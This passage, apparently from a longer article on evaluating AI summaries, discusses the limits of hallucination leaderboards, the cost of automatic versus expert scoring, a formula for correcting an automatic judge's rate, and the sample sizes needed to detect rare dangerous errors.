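Vectara's rates can look alarming partly because one bad claim fails a whole summary, as in Oumi's audit. FACTS scores also depend on the version of the test. LLM Stats lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, while the finished model scored 74.2% in December 2025.

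Neither leaderboard tests summaries of thinly documented subjects as people encounter them, because both supply the document instead of requiring a search for it. Vectara also limits a summary to 20% of its article's length, so the model must omit most of the text, but the score doesn't depend on what it omits. The Skarn Fell notice has 30 words, so its summary could have at most six, and "Carry three litres of water" would be a perfectly faithful one.

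Vectara leaves refusals out of the failure rate and reports them separately, while FACTS fails a response that doesn't properly address the request. Neither rule is designed for a partial answer, such as the noon rule plus a statement that the notice doesn't cover snow, so such an answer may score badly on both.

### Cheap scores and expert judgement

Automatic scores are useful mainly because they can be run at scale. Bal and Puhan generated 1,500 answers and scored each on four measures in five and a half hours, for about $11 in total. MedRAGChecker's small checkers cost about $0.0004 per claim. Kim and colleagues' study of medical retrieval, which used experts, needed about 100 judgements per answer. A developer who changes a prompt every day can't wait for that many judgements, but a cheap automatic score can still show whether a change helped, even if it is biased, as long as the bias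 is constant.

Expert judgments are also imperfect. Ji and colleagues found that annotators agreed poorly when they rated whole medical answers for correctness and completeness, though they agreed well on whether a list of claims matched an answer. Experts help most when the task requires knowing the consequences, such as deciding that leaving out a noon limit matters more than leaving out the view from the summit.

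Experts could write the list of critical statements once for each source, and a model could check every summary against it. For Skarn Fell, the club could write the list in a few minutes. For a rare disease, the specialists who maintain a clinic's patient page could do it whenever they update the page. The model would still make mistakes, so people would have to check a sample of its results and repeat the check whenever the model or the scoring rules changed.

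A labelled sample can also correct an automatic rate. Let *q* be the share of claims that the judge accepts, *a* the share of truly supported claims that it accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The true share of supported claims is then

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

With the error rates from Agnoli and colleagues' hand check, the formula gives their corrected figure for Google's health overviews, up from 47% to 57%. Because they had only 100 labels, the corrected figure is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. The correction also applies only to the average, so it can't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

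Detecting rare but fatal errors takes far larger samples. If experts read 100 summaries that the judge passed and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 summaries with no dangerous mistakes. Experts can reduce that work by reading more of the summaries in which a mistake could injure someone, such as those about doses, edible species or turn-round times.
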